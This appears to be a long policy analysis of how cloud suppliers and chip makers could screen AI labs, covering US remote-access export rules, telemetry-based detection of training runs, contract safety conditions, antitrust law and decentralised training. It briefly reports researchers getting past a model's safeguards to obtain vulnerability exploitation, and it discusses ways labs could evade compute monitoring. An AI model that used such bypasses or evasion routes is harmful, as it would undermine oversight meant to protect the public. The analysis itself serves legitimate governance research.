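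Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Even after the release, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the rule caused.

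On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times the size. If that is true, a limit on compute will slow Chinese labs less than one would expect from the chip numbers.

The rule could help small labs in other countries. It left 300 megawatts without tenants, enough for roughly eight clusters of 18,000 B200s, and the owners now need customers from those countries.

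The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and lawyers have raised most of the early objections. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable", and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen before. The complaint Egan and Heim made in 2023 also applies, because Chinese labs that lose access to rented American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones.

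### Kill switches, Europe and the UK

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models, but the bill doesn't seem to bind data centres. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the duty as one for AI companies. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control, and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing.

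A $20 million fine would hurt Reflection, since it equals about four days' rent for computing power. But a lab that had lost control of its model might not be able to comply, and the company that runs the machines would be best placed to help. SB 1047 would have required that company to be able to shut the model down. Roll Call's report on the new bill mentions no such duty, though a federal cybersecurity agency would decide later which companies the bill covers.

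The European Union's AI Act regulates those who make, sell or use AI, and doesn't require cloud companies to identify customers who train large models. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage their own cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was written to bring data centres of one megawatt or more under similar cybersecurity regulation. Both NIS2 and the UK bill require a host to protect its customers' systems, which is useful to a lab worried about theft, but neither requires it to ask what those customers are building.

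### Screening by country or by conduct

KYC checks by country and by safety require similar paperwork but very different judgements. To screen by country, a supplier looks up who owns the customer and checks the owner against a government list. To screen by safety, it needs a standard for the lab to meet, and governments have not provided one. It also needs evidence that the lab meets the standard and someone qualified to assess that evidence.

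| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | When it applies | What it screens for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal from 2023 | Total training compute near GPT-4's | Mostly country and ownership; safety if the law sets a standard |
| BIS proposal on cloud customers | No final rule | Any foreign customer; extra reports for large AI models | Foreign identity and cyber misuse |
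| California SB 1047, cluster rules | Vetoed in 2024 | Enough compute for a model above 10^26 operations | Size of model, whatever the country |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | Exports of advanced chips to most countries | Country, with security standards for data centres |
| BIS rule on H200 sales to China | In force since January 2026 | Licensed sales to China | Unauthorised remote users |
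| BIS rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Country of headquarters |
| Lawler's remote access bill | Passed the House | Remote use of controlled chips | Country |
| "Kill switch" bill | Introduced in July 2026 | Models that a federal agency would define | Dangerous behaviour, but no known duty on hosts |

BIS fears that foreign governments could use models trained on American chips to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These reasons sound like safety, but the test BIS chose is where a lab is headquartered. An American lab can rent 18,000 chips in Norway without a licence even if it has no safety plan, while a Chinese lab needs one for 400 B200s, however careful it is.

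In the current system, the closest thing to a safety condition would be a term in the licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and can attach conditions, much as the US government did with G42. BIS could ask for tests of dangerous abilities in the same way, but only from customers who need a licence, and American labs mostly don't.

In June 2026 the US government used a nationality rule to deal with a safety problem. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that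 month.

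## Can a supplier tell what its customer is training?

To screen labs by safety instead of nationality, a supplier would need evidence of what the labs do with its chips. A supplier can usually tell from its own records that a customer is training a large model, and roughly how large, but not what the model is learning, what the lab wants it for, or whether it is dangerous.

### What a supplier's records contain

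Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they know about their customers. The data falls into four layers:

- Billing records give the type and number of chips, how the chips connect, and the hours of use. A customer can hardly falsify these.
- Cluster records give the power draw, the traffic between machines, and the amount of data entering or leaving. Suppliers collect them to send bills and keep the hardware healthy.
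- Machine records give how busy each chip and its memory are. Some suppliers collect them.
- Code, training data and training settings stay with the customer. Suppliers normally neither keep nor inspect them.

A supplier can put an upper bound on a customer's training compute from billing records alone, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time. Suppose a lab rents 18,000 B200s. At peak speed they could complete 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so for the first 28 days the supplier can be confident that the lab hasn't passed 10^26 operations on them. At a realistic speed, the lab would need about 64 days to reach that total with every chip working on the same run.

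Billing records are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for proving one. A lab that rents 2,000 B200s for 90 days can't have used more than 3.5 × 10^25 operations on them. A lab that rents 18,000 for the same period might have trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, or used the same compute for hundreds of small experiments.

The bound also depends on the number format. The figures above assume 16-bit numbers, but a B200 works twice as fast on 8-bit ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that Inflection trained a large model in an 8-bit format, so a cautious supplier would double its estimate. They also conclude that number format is an unreliable way to tell training from serving.

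Power readings can tighten the bound on how much computing a customer has done. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so a month of low readings means most of the chip-hours went unused. But power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the readings give only an estimate.

### Training or serving?

*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department, lists signs that distinguish a large training run from serving users.

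| Signal | Large training run | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the customer orders | Thousands of chips with fast links | Small groups of chips, which can be far apart |
| Traffic leaving the cluster | Little | Constant, to many internet addresses |
| Activity over a day | Steady, with irregular breaks for faults | Falls at night, when demand is low |
| Pattern across chips | Nearly all chips do the same step at once | Groups of chips work independently |

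A supplier rarely needs to look for these signs with its largest customers, because its engineers help design the cluster and will know what it is for. Automatic classification is more useful when a customer says its chips are only for serving models, or won't say what they are for. Cloud companies already use similar methods to catch cryptocurrency miners.

Early tests were encouraging but not very realistic. Researchers sorted AI jobs by model design with 95 percent accuracy, using a set of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run such test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

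In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect whether a chip was being used for training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine readings from the chip every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings don't reveal the customer's data. A classifier built from them was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

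Even with a 3 percent error rate, most alarms would be false if few clusters were secretly being used for training. Suppose a supplier checks 1,000 clusters and ten are. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four alarms would be false. Repeating the check helps only if the errors are random, and they may not be if a customer's ordinary work looks like training. The supplier would have to question a flagged customer before concluding that it was training.

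The largest machines in the test had eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands. The larger scale may help the supplier, because training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognise than training on one.

A customer who controls the machine's software might also falsify the readings, so other researchers have measured the electricity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been fitted to. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in serving.

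*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that records a GPU's supply current during only the work the customer has declared, serving and idling, and flags anything that looks different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This would suit a supplier whose customer has promised to only serve a model. But at that rate, separate monitors on 18,000 chips would raise about 2,000 false alarms an hour, so the supplier would need a way to combine them. If training gets into the initial recording, the monitor may also miss later training without any sign that it has failed.

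A supplier might be able to detect training with a single power meter for the whole building. In a training run, thousands of chips switch in step between computing and exchanging results, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm and caught at least 96 percent of training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. However, all the data were simulated, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector.

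Some evidence from real data centres suggests that training and serving draw power differently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud clusters in which training peaks came within about 3 percent of the power limit, because the chips peaked together. Serving peaks stayed about 21 percent below the limit.

Disguising training made it harder to detect in most of these tests, though not in Kimpson's check of declared work. The disguise also usually wastes compute.

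### What the records leave out

A supplier can't tell from power use or network traffic what data a lab is training on. This matters for biology because President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, than for other models. That threshold was 10^23 operations, which a cluster of 18,000 B200s would reach in about an hour and a half. The supplier's records would look much the same if the lab were training on ordinary text.

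The supplier also cannot see what the training is for. Further training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to stop refusing them, and both jobs could use the same chips for the same number of hours.

The supplier also can't learn what the model can do or how it performed in safety tests. A test for dangerous abilities consists mostly of asking a finished model questions, which looks like serving in the supplier's records. The supplier would struggle to distinguish a lab that spent two weeks testing on 1,000 chips from one that spent them on product demonstrations. Heim and colleagues concluded that a supplier couldn't confirm that a particular test had taken place without access to the customer's code and data, which cloud companies promise not to look at.

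A supplier can see less when a lab rents whole physical machines, known as bare metal, because the lab runs all the software itself. The supplier keeps the billing, power and network records but has trouble collecting the machine records. Frontier labs are likely to want machines to themselves, so a supplier may lack its most detailed data on the customers that matter most.

Confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chips work on it, protects the code and weights even from a supplier that breaks its promise. Nvidia also turns off the H100's performance counters in this mode, because a spy could use them to learn about the workload. The supplier still knows how many chips the lab has and how much power they draw.

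The same technology could also give the supplier more evidence. A lab could use the chips' signed records to prove, without revealing the model, that it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully demonstrated this in commercial use.

Resale can hide the customer from a supplier. In Anthropic's deal with Lambda, the developer Hut 8 leases the data centre to Nvidia, so Hut 8 could meter the electricity without having any contract with Anthropic. Representative Lawler's remote access bill could help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), export rules issued under it would require cloud companies to verify end users as well as buyers.

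### Labs with several suppliers

A lab with three suppliers might use 4 × 10^25 operations on each one's chips to train a single model. The total would be above 10^26, but no supplier would have a record of more than its own 4 × 10^25. The lab may not be trying to hide anything, since using several suppliers is also its best protection against losing one.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that suppliers report every sizeable job, perhaps anything above 10^24 operations, to a central body under a code that identifies the customer. The body would add up each customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It would flag a customer whose combined total or speed was high enough for a frontier run.

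Seferis and Fist argue from stated assumptions and didn't test the method on real records. They assume, among other things, that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, which looks out of date. At least eleven rent out very large clusters or are building them: the three main hyperscalers plus Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, Sharon AI and Firmus. Seferis and Fist say the exact number matters little, but the total is complete only if every supplier reports, including those in countries that don't require it.

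To ease the antitrust problem, Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two suppliers find out that they share a large customer without revealing the rest of their customer lists.

### Does compute say anything about danger?

Compute would be a convenient measure of danger for suppliers if they can measure it better than anything else. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using it. Dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models. Outsiders can check compute without learning a lab's secrets, and a supplier can estimate it when the lab signs the contract, before there is a model to test. A run ten times as large also costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold leaves small developers alone.

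More efficient training methods weaken that last argument over time. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the estimate is right, a model that needed that much compute then would need about 4 × 10^24 operations three years later, which is below even the European Union's threshold. The example cluster could train it in less than three days. A fixed threshold would therefore still cover models with the newest abilities, but miss later models that reach the same abilities with less compute.

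Distillation makes it harder for a supplier to tell what its customer is training, because a lab that trains its model on a stronger model's answers benefits from compute that another company paid for, possibly on another supplier's chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers gain from each new generation of American models in this way.

Another objection concerns training after the main run. In reasoning training, a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that an operation used for this can improve a model far more than an extra operation in the main run, so adding the two together is misleading. DeepSeek, for example, reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, 5 percent of what V3 itself had taken.

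The gap in compute between the main training run and later reasoning training has narrowed at some labs. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reasoning training as for the main run. A compute threshold that counts both stages will cover such a model, but a supplier may have trouble recognising the later stage, because much of it consists of generating practice answers, which looks like serving a model to users. Rahman and Tajdari don't list this kind of training among their test jobs.

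A threshold on training compute ignores the compute spent when people use a model, which can also improve its performance. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent at a low compute setting and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much, though its training compute was the same both times. A supplier can measure this extra compute only if it hosts the finished model.

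These objections rule out compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is. They are weaker against the more modest use that Heim and Koessler favour, which is to identify labs that deserve a closer look. A supplier that finds a customer above the 10^26 threshold has good reason to ask about its safety tests, though a customer below it may need them just as much.

### Which conditions could a supplier check?

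| Condition on the lab | What the supplier's own records show | What else the supplier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below an agreed amount of compute | An upper bound for its own chips | Other suppliers' records |
| Give notice before a run above 10^26 | Whether such a run was possible | The lab's account of its runs |
| Use the chips only for serving | Usually enough to raise an alarm | The lab's explanation |
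| Keep the weights secure | Large transfers out of the cluster, but not their contents | A security audit of the lab |
| Publish a safety framework | Nothing | The published document |
| Leave dangerous biological data out of training | Nothing | An audit of the training data |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Nothing useful | An outside tester's report |
| Delay release if a test fails | A jump in user traffic, if the lab serves the model there | The test result, and notice of any release elsewhere |

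The records are most useful for checking what a lab says about itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers ask large customers to declare what they are running, then compare the declarations with the records. If a lab says it used its cluster only for small experiments, but the chips worked in step for two months with almost no outside traffic, the supplier has grounds to ask again.

A lab's statements about safety are much harder for a supplier to check. SpaceX could work out from its invoices when Reflection had rented enough compute for a run of 10^26 operations. But only Reflection, or someone it had allowed to test the model, could tell SpaceX whether Reflection had assessed the finished model's risks, as it promised in October 2025.

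## Could suppliers make safety conditions hold?

A supplier can't tell from its own records whether a lab has tested its model, so a safety condition has to name someone who can verify this and state what happens if the tests go badly. The condition must also work even though the lab can rent elsewhere, and it must comply with competition law, which can restrict agreements between sellers on whom to refuse.

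### What the contract would contain

Existing cloud terms already let suppliers suspend a customer, but they include no standard for a lab to meet and no outside party to apply it. The table outlines a fuller condition, and each part has a precedent in another industry.

| Part | Example of a term | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Duties start once the lab has used 12 million B200 chip-hours | Loan terms that apply only once a borrower has drawn a set amount |
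| Standard | Named tests for dangerous abilities before release, and a named security level for the weights | Cyber insurers that insist on two-step logins; security conditions in export licences |
| Judge | An outside evaluator whom neither side can dismiss alone | The independent engineer in project finance |
| Reporting | Pass or fail to the supplier, details to a government body | Borrowers' regular compliance certificates; reports under export licences |
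| Remedies | Notice, time to correct, no new large runs, then suspension | Loan defaults with a period to put things right |

The trigger is the easy part to check, because the supplier's invoices record chip-hours. Even at peak speed, 12 million B200 chip-hours provide just under 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers, though 8-bit training would need a lower trigger. At realistic speeds, a lab that reached the trigger would be less than halfway through a run of 10^26 operations, so it would still have time to arrange the tests.

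Lenders have long relied on independent experts to judge whether a borrower has met their conditions. When a bank finances a power station, it usually releases the money in stages, and an independent engineer must certify each stage first. The borrower normally pays the engineer, but the engineer's duty is to the lenders. An independent evaluator could assess an AI lab in the same way, and the supplier would never need to see the model's weights. Heim and colleagues describe compute providers as intermediaries between labs and regulators, which suggests that a government body could instead judge whether a lab has met the conditions, leaving the supplier only to carry out the decision. That would suit suppliers such as SpaceX and Google, which are poor judges of the labs they supply because they compete with them.

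Setting the standard is much harder, because nobody has the kind of experience with frontier models that insurers and lenders rely on. Insurers know how often ships sink, but no comparable record links a model's score on a biology test to the chance of an attack, so any pass mark would be a judgement call. A supplier could start more modestly by requiring the lab to follow a safety framework that the lab itself has published.

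Inspections of a lab's security should be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this point about a US bill against chip smuggling, which would accept "periodic" audits as one way to check where chips are. Chip owners who know the audit date can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors follow the same principle.

The supplier's remedies should escalate gradually. A contract might give the lab two weeks to answer a notice and another month to correct the problem. If the problem remained, the supplier would refuse new runs above the trigger but leave existing services running. Its last step would be to suspend the cluster while preserving the lab's checkpoints. The supplier could suspend the cluster immediately only if the evaluator confirmed an emergency, such as stolen weights. Amazon gave Parler about 30 hours'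 notice before suspending it, which is far too short for a lab that has to find thousands of linked chips elsewhere.

The contract also has to specify how a suspension ends, because otherwise a suspended lab would have to negotiate an end to it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Anthropic's view that a credible pause requires settling beforehand what starts it, what lifts it and who decides. The paper also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test stops work, investigates, and resumes once the model meets thresholds set in advance.

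### When would a lab accept?

A simple model helps here. Let *c* be what the condition costs the lab and *m* what moving would cost:

m = months of delay × cost of each month of delay

The lab accepts while *c* is smaller than *m*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that changing supplier would delay a lab by three months, and that each month of delay costs it $50 million in wasted salaries, lost sales and lost ground to competitors. Moving would then cost $150 million. The lab would therefore agree if its supplier asked for a $20 million safety audit, but would move if the supplier asked it to stop for six months, which would cost $300 million.

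| Situation (invented) | Cost of leaving | $20 million audit | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier asks, chips are scarce, moving takes three months | $150 million | Accepts | Leaves |
| One supplier asks, chips are plentiful, moving takes ten days | $17 million | Leaves | Leaves |
| Every supplier asks, and building a site takes two years | $1.2 billion, plus the site | Accepts | Accepts |

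When chips are plentiful, the lab will switch suppliers to avoid even a modest audit. If every supplier sets the same condition, the lab gains nothing by moving and can only build its own site or give up. But a single supplier with enough spare chips and no condition would put the lab back in one of the first two rows. That supplier could also charge more. In the scarce case, the lab would pay up to $150 million extra to avoid the pause, because the pause costs $300 million and moving costs $150 million.

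A supplier that rents out 18,000 chips at $6 per chip-hour earns about $79 million a month. In the spring of 2026, a supplier that lost a tenant could have found another almost at once, so insisting on a safety condition would have cost it very little. When demand is weak, it might lose that income for months. Scarcity therefore makes suppliers more willing to set conditions and labs more willing to accept them. Both effects fade when rents fall, as they did in November.

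A lab may also accept a condition when it signs but leave the supplier if its model fails the audit, which is the case the condition was written for. Suppose the contract requires the audit, plus a six-month pause if the model fails, and the lab thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of failing. When it signs, it expects the condition to cost $20 million + 0.1 × $300 million = $50 million, well below the $150 million cost of leaving, so it agrees. If the model then fails, the pause costs $300 million, so the lab leaves.

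In theory, a deposit would fix this. If the lab had to forfeit more than $150 million for leaving with a failed model, staying would be cheaper. But courts might not allow it. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a supplier that quickly finds a new tenant loses little. English courts are more flexible. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and a supplier could argue that preventing its chips from contributing to a disaster is one. A small lab would also have to find the money for the deposit on top of any rent the supplier wants in advance.

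Another fix, borrowed from ship insurance, is to make the next supplier check a lab's record. Private bodies called classification societies inspect ships, and insurers usually require a ship to hold a valid certificate from one. Owners used to escape expensive repairs by switching to a more lenient society. The leading societies responded by agreeing that a new society must get the ship's record from the old one, and see that overdue repairs are done, before it takes the ship on. Cloud companies could likewise ask a new customer's last evaluator for its file, so that they would know if the lab had failed a test.

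### Ways out

Neoclouds are the most obvious alternative for a lab that wants to avoid a supplier's safety conditions. They need tenants in order to repay their loans, and Anthropic's deal with Volta showed that even a very new neocloud can become a serious supplier. But neoclouds depend on lenders and on Nvidia, and either could require a safety condition as part of the financing.

Governments also provide compute. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes how the Italian company Domyn scaled up training of a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European public machines, which engineers had previously thought unworkable. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, so it takes far less compute than its size suggests. Even so, a fairly large run is now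 possible on a public machine. The United States and Britain have public programmes too, but they weren't designed to give a start-up 18,000 chips for months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that they exist to narrow the gap between industry and others, such as academics.

A lab that moves to public compute still depends on a supplier. Public computing centres normally allocate time by application, so a government could ask for safety tests as part of the application. Foreign governments may not want to, since many of them pay for compute to get a strong AI company of their own. Moving to a foreign site that uses American chips is a less effective way to avoid conditions, because the US government can attach them to the chips' export licence, as it did with G42.

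Building a site is too slow for a lab that has to answer a notice within weeks. It could work for a lab that plans ahead, as Mistral did, although Mistral still had to buy its chips from Nvidia.

Labs may also be able to train without a big cluster. Chips usually exchange results at every training step. In low-communication training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends out a compressed record of its changes. The sites merge these changes and continue training. This method sends so little data that it can run over the internet.

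*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. Distributed training spreads a run over several clusters, while decentralised training pools machines contributed by a community.

The largest decentralised training run to date produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), more than 70 independent participants trained it over the public internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone could join the run. When the project announced the model in March 2026, the technical paper *Covenant-72B* (2026) described it as well ahead of earlier decentralised runs in both size and compute. It scored 67.1 on a standard multiple-choice exam, about the same as Meta's Llama 2 70B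 from 2023.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about one two-hundredth of 10^26. The gap with the leading labs is wider. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The largest active network Epoch AI had found ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter that summarised the study in January. At that speed, the network would need three and a half years to reach 10^26. The example cluster of 18,000 B200s is twenty times faster. BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter run on the same network, but no such run is known to have been completed.

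Some researchers think this gap will close. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work showing that large-scale training can now run with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines, and warns that within a decade outsiders could be unable to detect frontier runs. It also discusses the sceptic Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing.

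But using less bandwidth doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs. A run of 10^26 operations still takes about 28 million chip-hours on B200s, and somebody owns every one of those chips. Volunteers with a few machines each are unlikely to supply enough of them soon. A small lab could more realistically rent five medium-sized clusters from five suppliers and link them. If one supplier then set a condition and the lab refused, the lab would lose a fifth of its speed, or 0.6 months of work over the same three-month search for a replacement. With the invented costs above, leaving would cost $30 million instead of $150 million. The lab would still pay for the $20 million audit, but it would refuse a condition that cost much more. No single supplier could stop the run either, which is what Kryś and colleagues mean when they warn that such training is harder to shut down.

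### May one supplier refuse a customer?

Suppliers in the United States could usually make safety conditions hold. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a seller that is not trying to create a monopoly may announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell, and then refuse. A safety condition that a cloud company publishes and applies on its own fits that description well.

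The rule is stricter for a monopolist. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, discusses whether Nvidia could break the law by favouring companies it has invested in while chips are short. The article relies on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth and lost the resulting lawsuit. Such a case would be difficult to win today, because the Supreme Court described *Aspen Skiing* in 2004 as near the outer limit of what the law forbids, and a lab would also have to prove that its supplier had monopoly power. No single cloud company obviously has it, but Nvidia might. Nvidia would be much safer legally if it applied the same condition to the labs it partly owns as to other labs.

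Labs can't expect much help from the courts if a supplier uses safety as an excuse to hurt a rival. The major AI model providers reserve the right to disconnect app developers who compete with them, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* concludes that current US antitrust law is unlikely to give those developers a remedy. A lab cut off by SpaceX or Google would have a similar complaint, and probably no remedy either unless its contract provided one.

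### May suppliers refuse together?

Suppliers would have the most power if they all set the same condition, but agreeing to do so could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. They can treat a joint refusal to sell, or group boycott, this way, especially if the companies involved control something their targets can't do without. A dozen suppliers with nearly all the large clusters would come close to having that kind of control.

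Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead, who writes about labs that agree to pause together, points to *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A 1986 case is closer to a supplier boycott. Dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that this protected patients, but they lost the case.

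Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who don't follow federal policy. The firm commitments, checks and penalties that make an agreement effective are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

Critics have already raised the boycott argument against Project Glasswing, in which about 40 large companies share security information and get access to an advanced AI model that others can't use. ProMarket has warned that this could count as a concerted refusal to deal, possibly illegal without further inquiry. A March 2026 Lawfare article argued that the impression that enforcers might act is enough to deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety.

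Suppliers could lower the risk by keeping their decisions separate. An independent body, open to labs as well as suppliers, would write the standard. Each supplier would decide alone whether to adopt it, and wouldn't tell the others whom it had refused. Felstead considers a version in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor and finds it more defensible than a direct agreement, though still not safe. But suppliers who can't discuss customers can't warn each other about a lab that has just failed a test.

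Government could remove most of the antitrust risk. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about business collaborations, according to a comment by the Mercatus Center. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work. The cleanest solution is a statute requiring suppliers to check for an evaluator's certificate, because complying with it wouldn't be a conspiracy.

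### Europe's stricter view of dominant firms

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty covers agreements between companies, much as Section 1 does. Article 102 forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, for example by imposing unfair terms or treating similar customers differently. European courts presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant, unless there are exceptional circumstances. Nvidia probably meets that test in AI chips.

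The most relevant precedent concerns nail guns. Hilti, a dominant maker, refused to supply its cartridge strips to customers unless they also bought its nails, and argued that other makers' nails were unsafe. The court rejected this in 1991, saying that authorities existed to enforce safety laws and that a dominant company had no business acting on its own initiative to drive out products it considered dangerous. Because the ruling concerns dominant companies, a cloud company with a fifth of the market could ignore it, but Nvidia couldn't and would be wise to get a regulator to adopt the standard first.

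In 2009 the ship inspectors' association had to promise the European Commission fairer membership rules. The Commission feared that the association was keeping out other inspection societies, in breach of Article 101, the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. An association of AI evaluators would also have to admit newcomers on published criteria.

A newer law, the EU's Data Act, also weakens suppliers where it applies, because it makes leaving a strict one cheaper. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to let customers switch with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching. It was written for ordinary business customers, and parts of it don't apply to services built specially for one customer, which a frontier cluster may be.

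### The chip maker or the cloud company?

Nvidia seems better placed than a cloud company to set a safety condition, because a lab can change cloud companies more easily than it can change chips. In the invented example, suppose that a lab leaving Nvidia must spend four months rewriting software on top of the three-month wait. Leaving would then cost $350 million, and the lab would accept even the six-month pause instead.

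Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it has little control over it. Nvidia usually sells to a cloud company or a server maker, has no contract with the lab, and can't see what the chips are doing. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a single customer by closing its accounts.

Some policymakers want to give chip makers a remote off switch. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects this completely, comparing it to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for your parking brake. It mainly argues that any built-in way to disable a chip is a single point of failure that hackers could use, and that the same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

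The security argument against kill switches is good, because a stolen master key could stop data centres all over the world. Nvidia also objects to secrecy, but a lock that buyers knew about and agreed to would avoid that objection. Cloud companies can already turn off the machines they rent out, so they don't need a kill switch to enforce a safety condition. It would matter mainly for labs that own their chips.

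NVIDIA accepts optional software that the customer controls, and now plans to require some customers to use software that reports where their chips are. It launched this software as an option in December 2025 and gave an assurance that it contained no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips to American export officials. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

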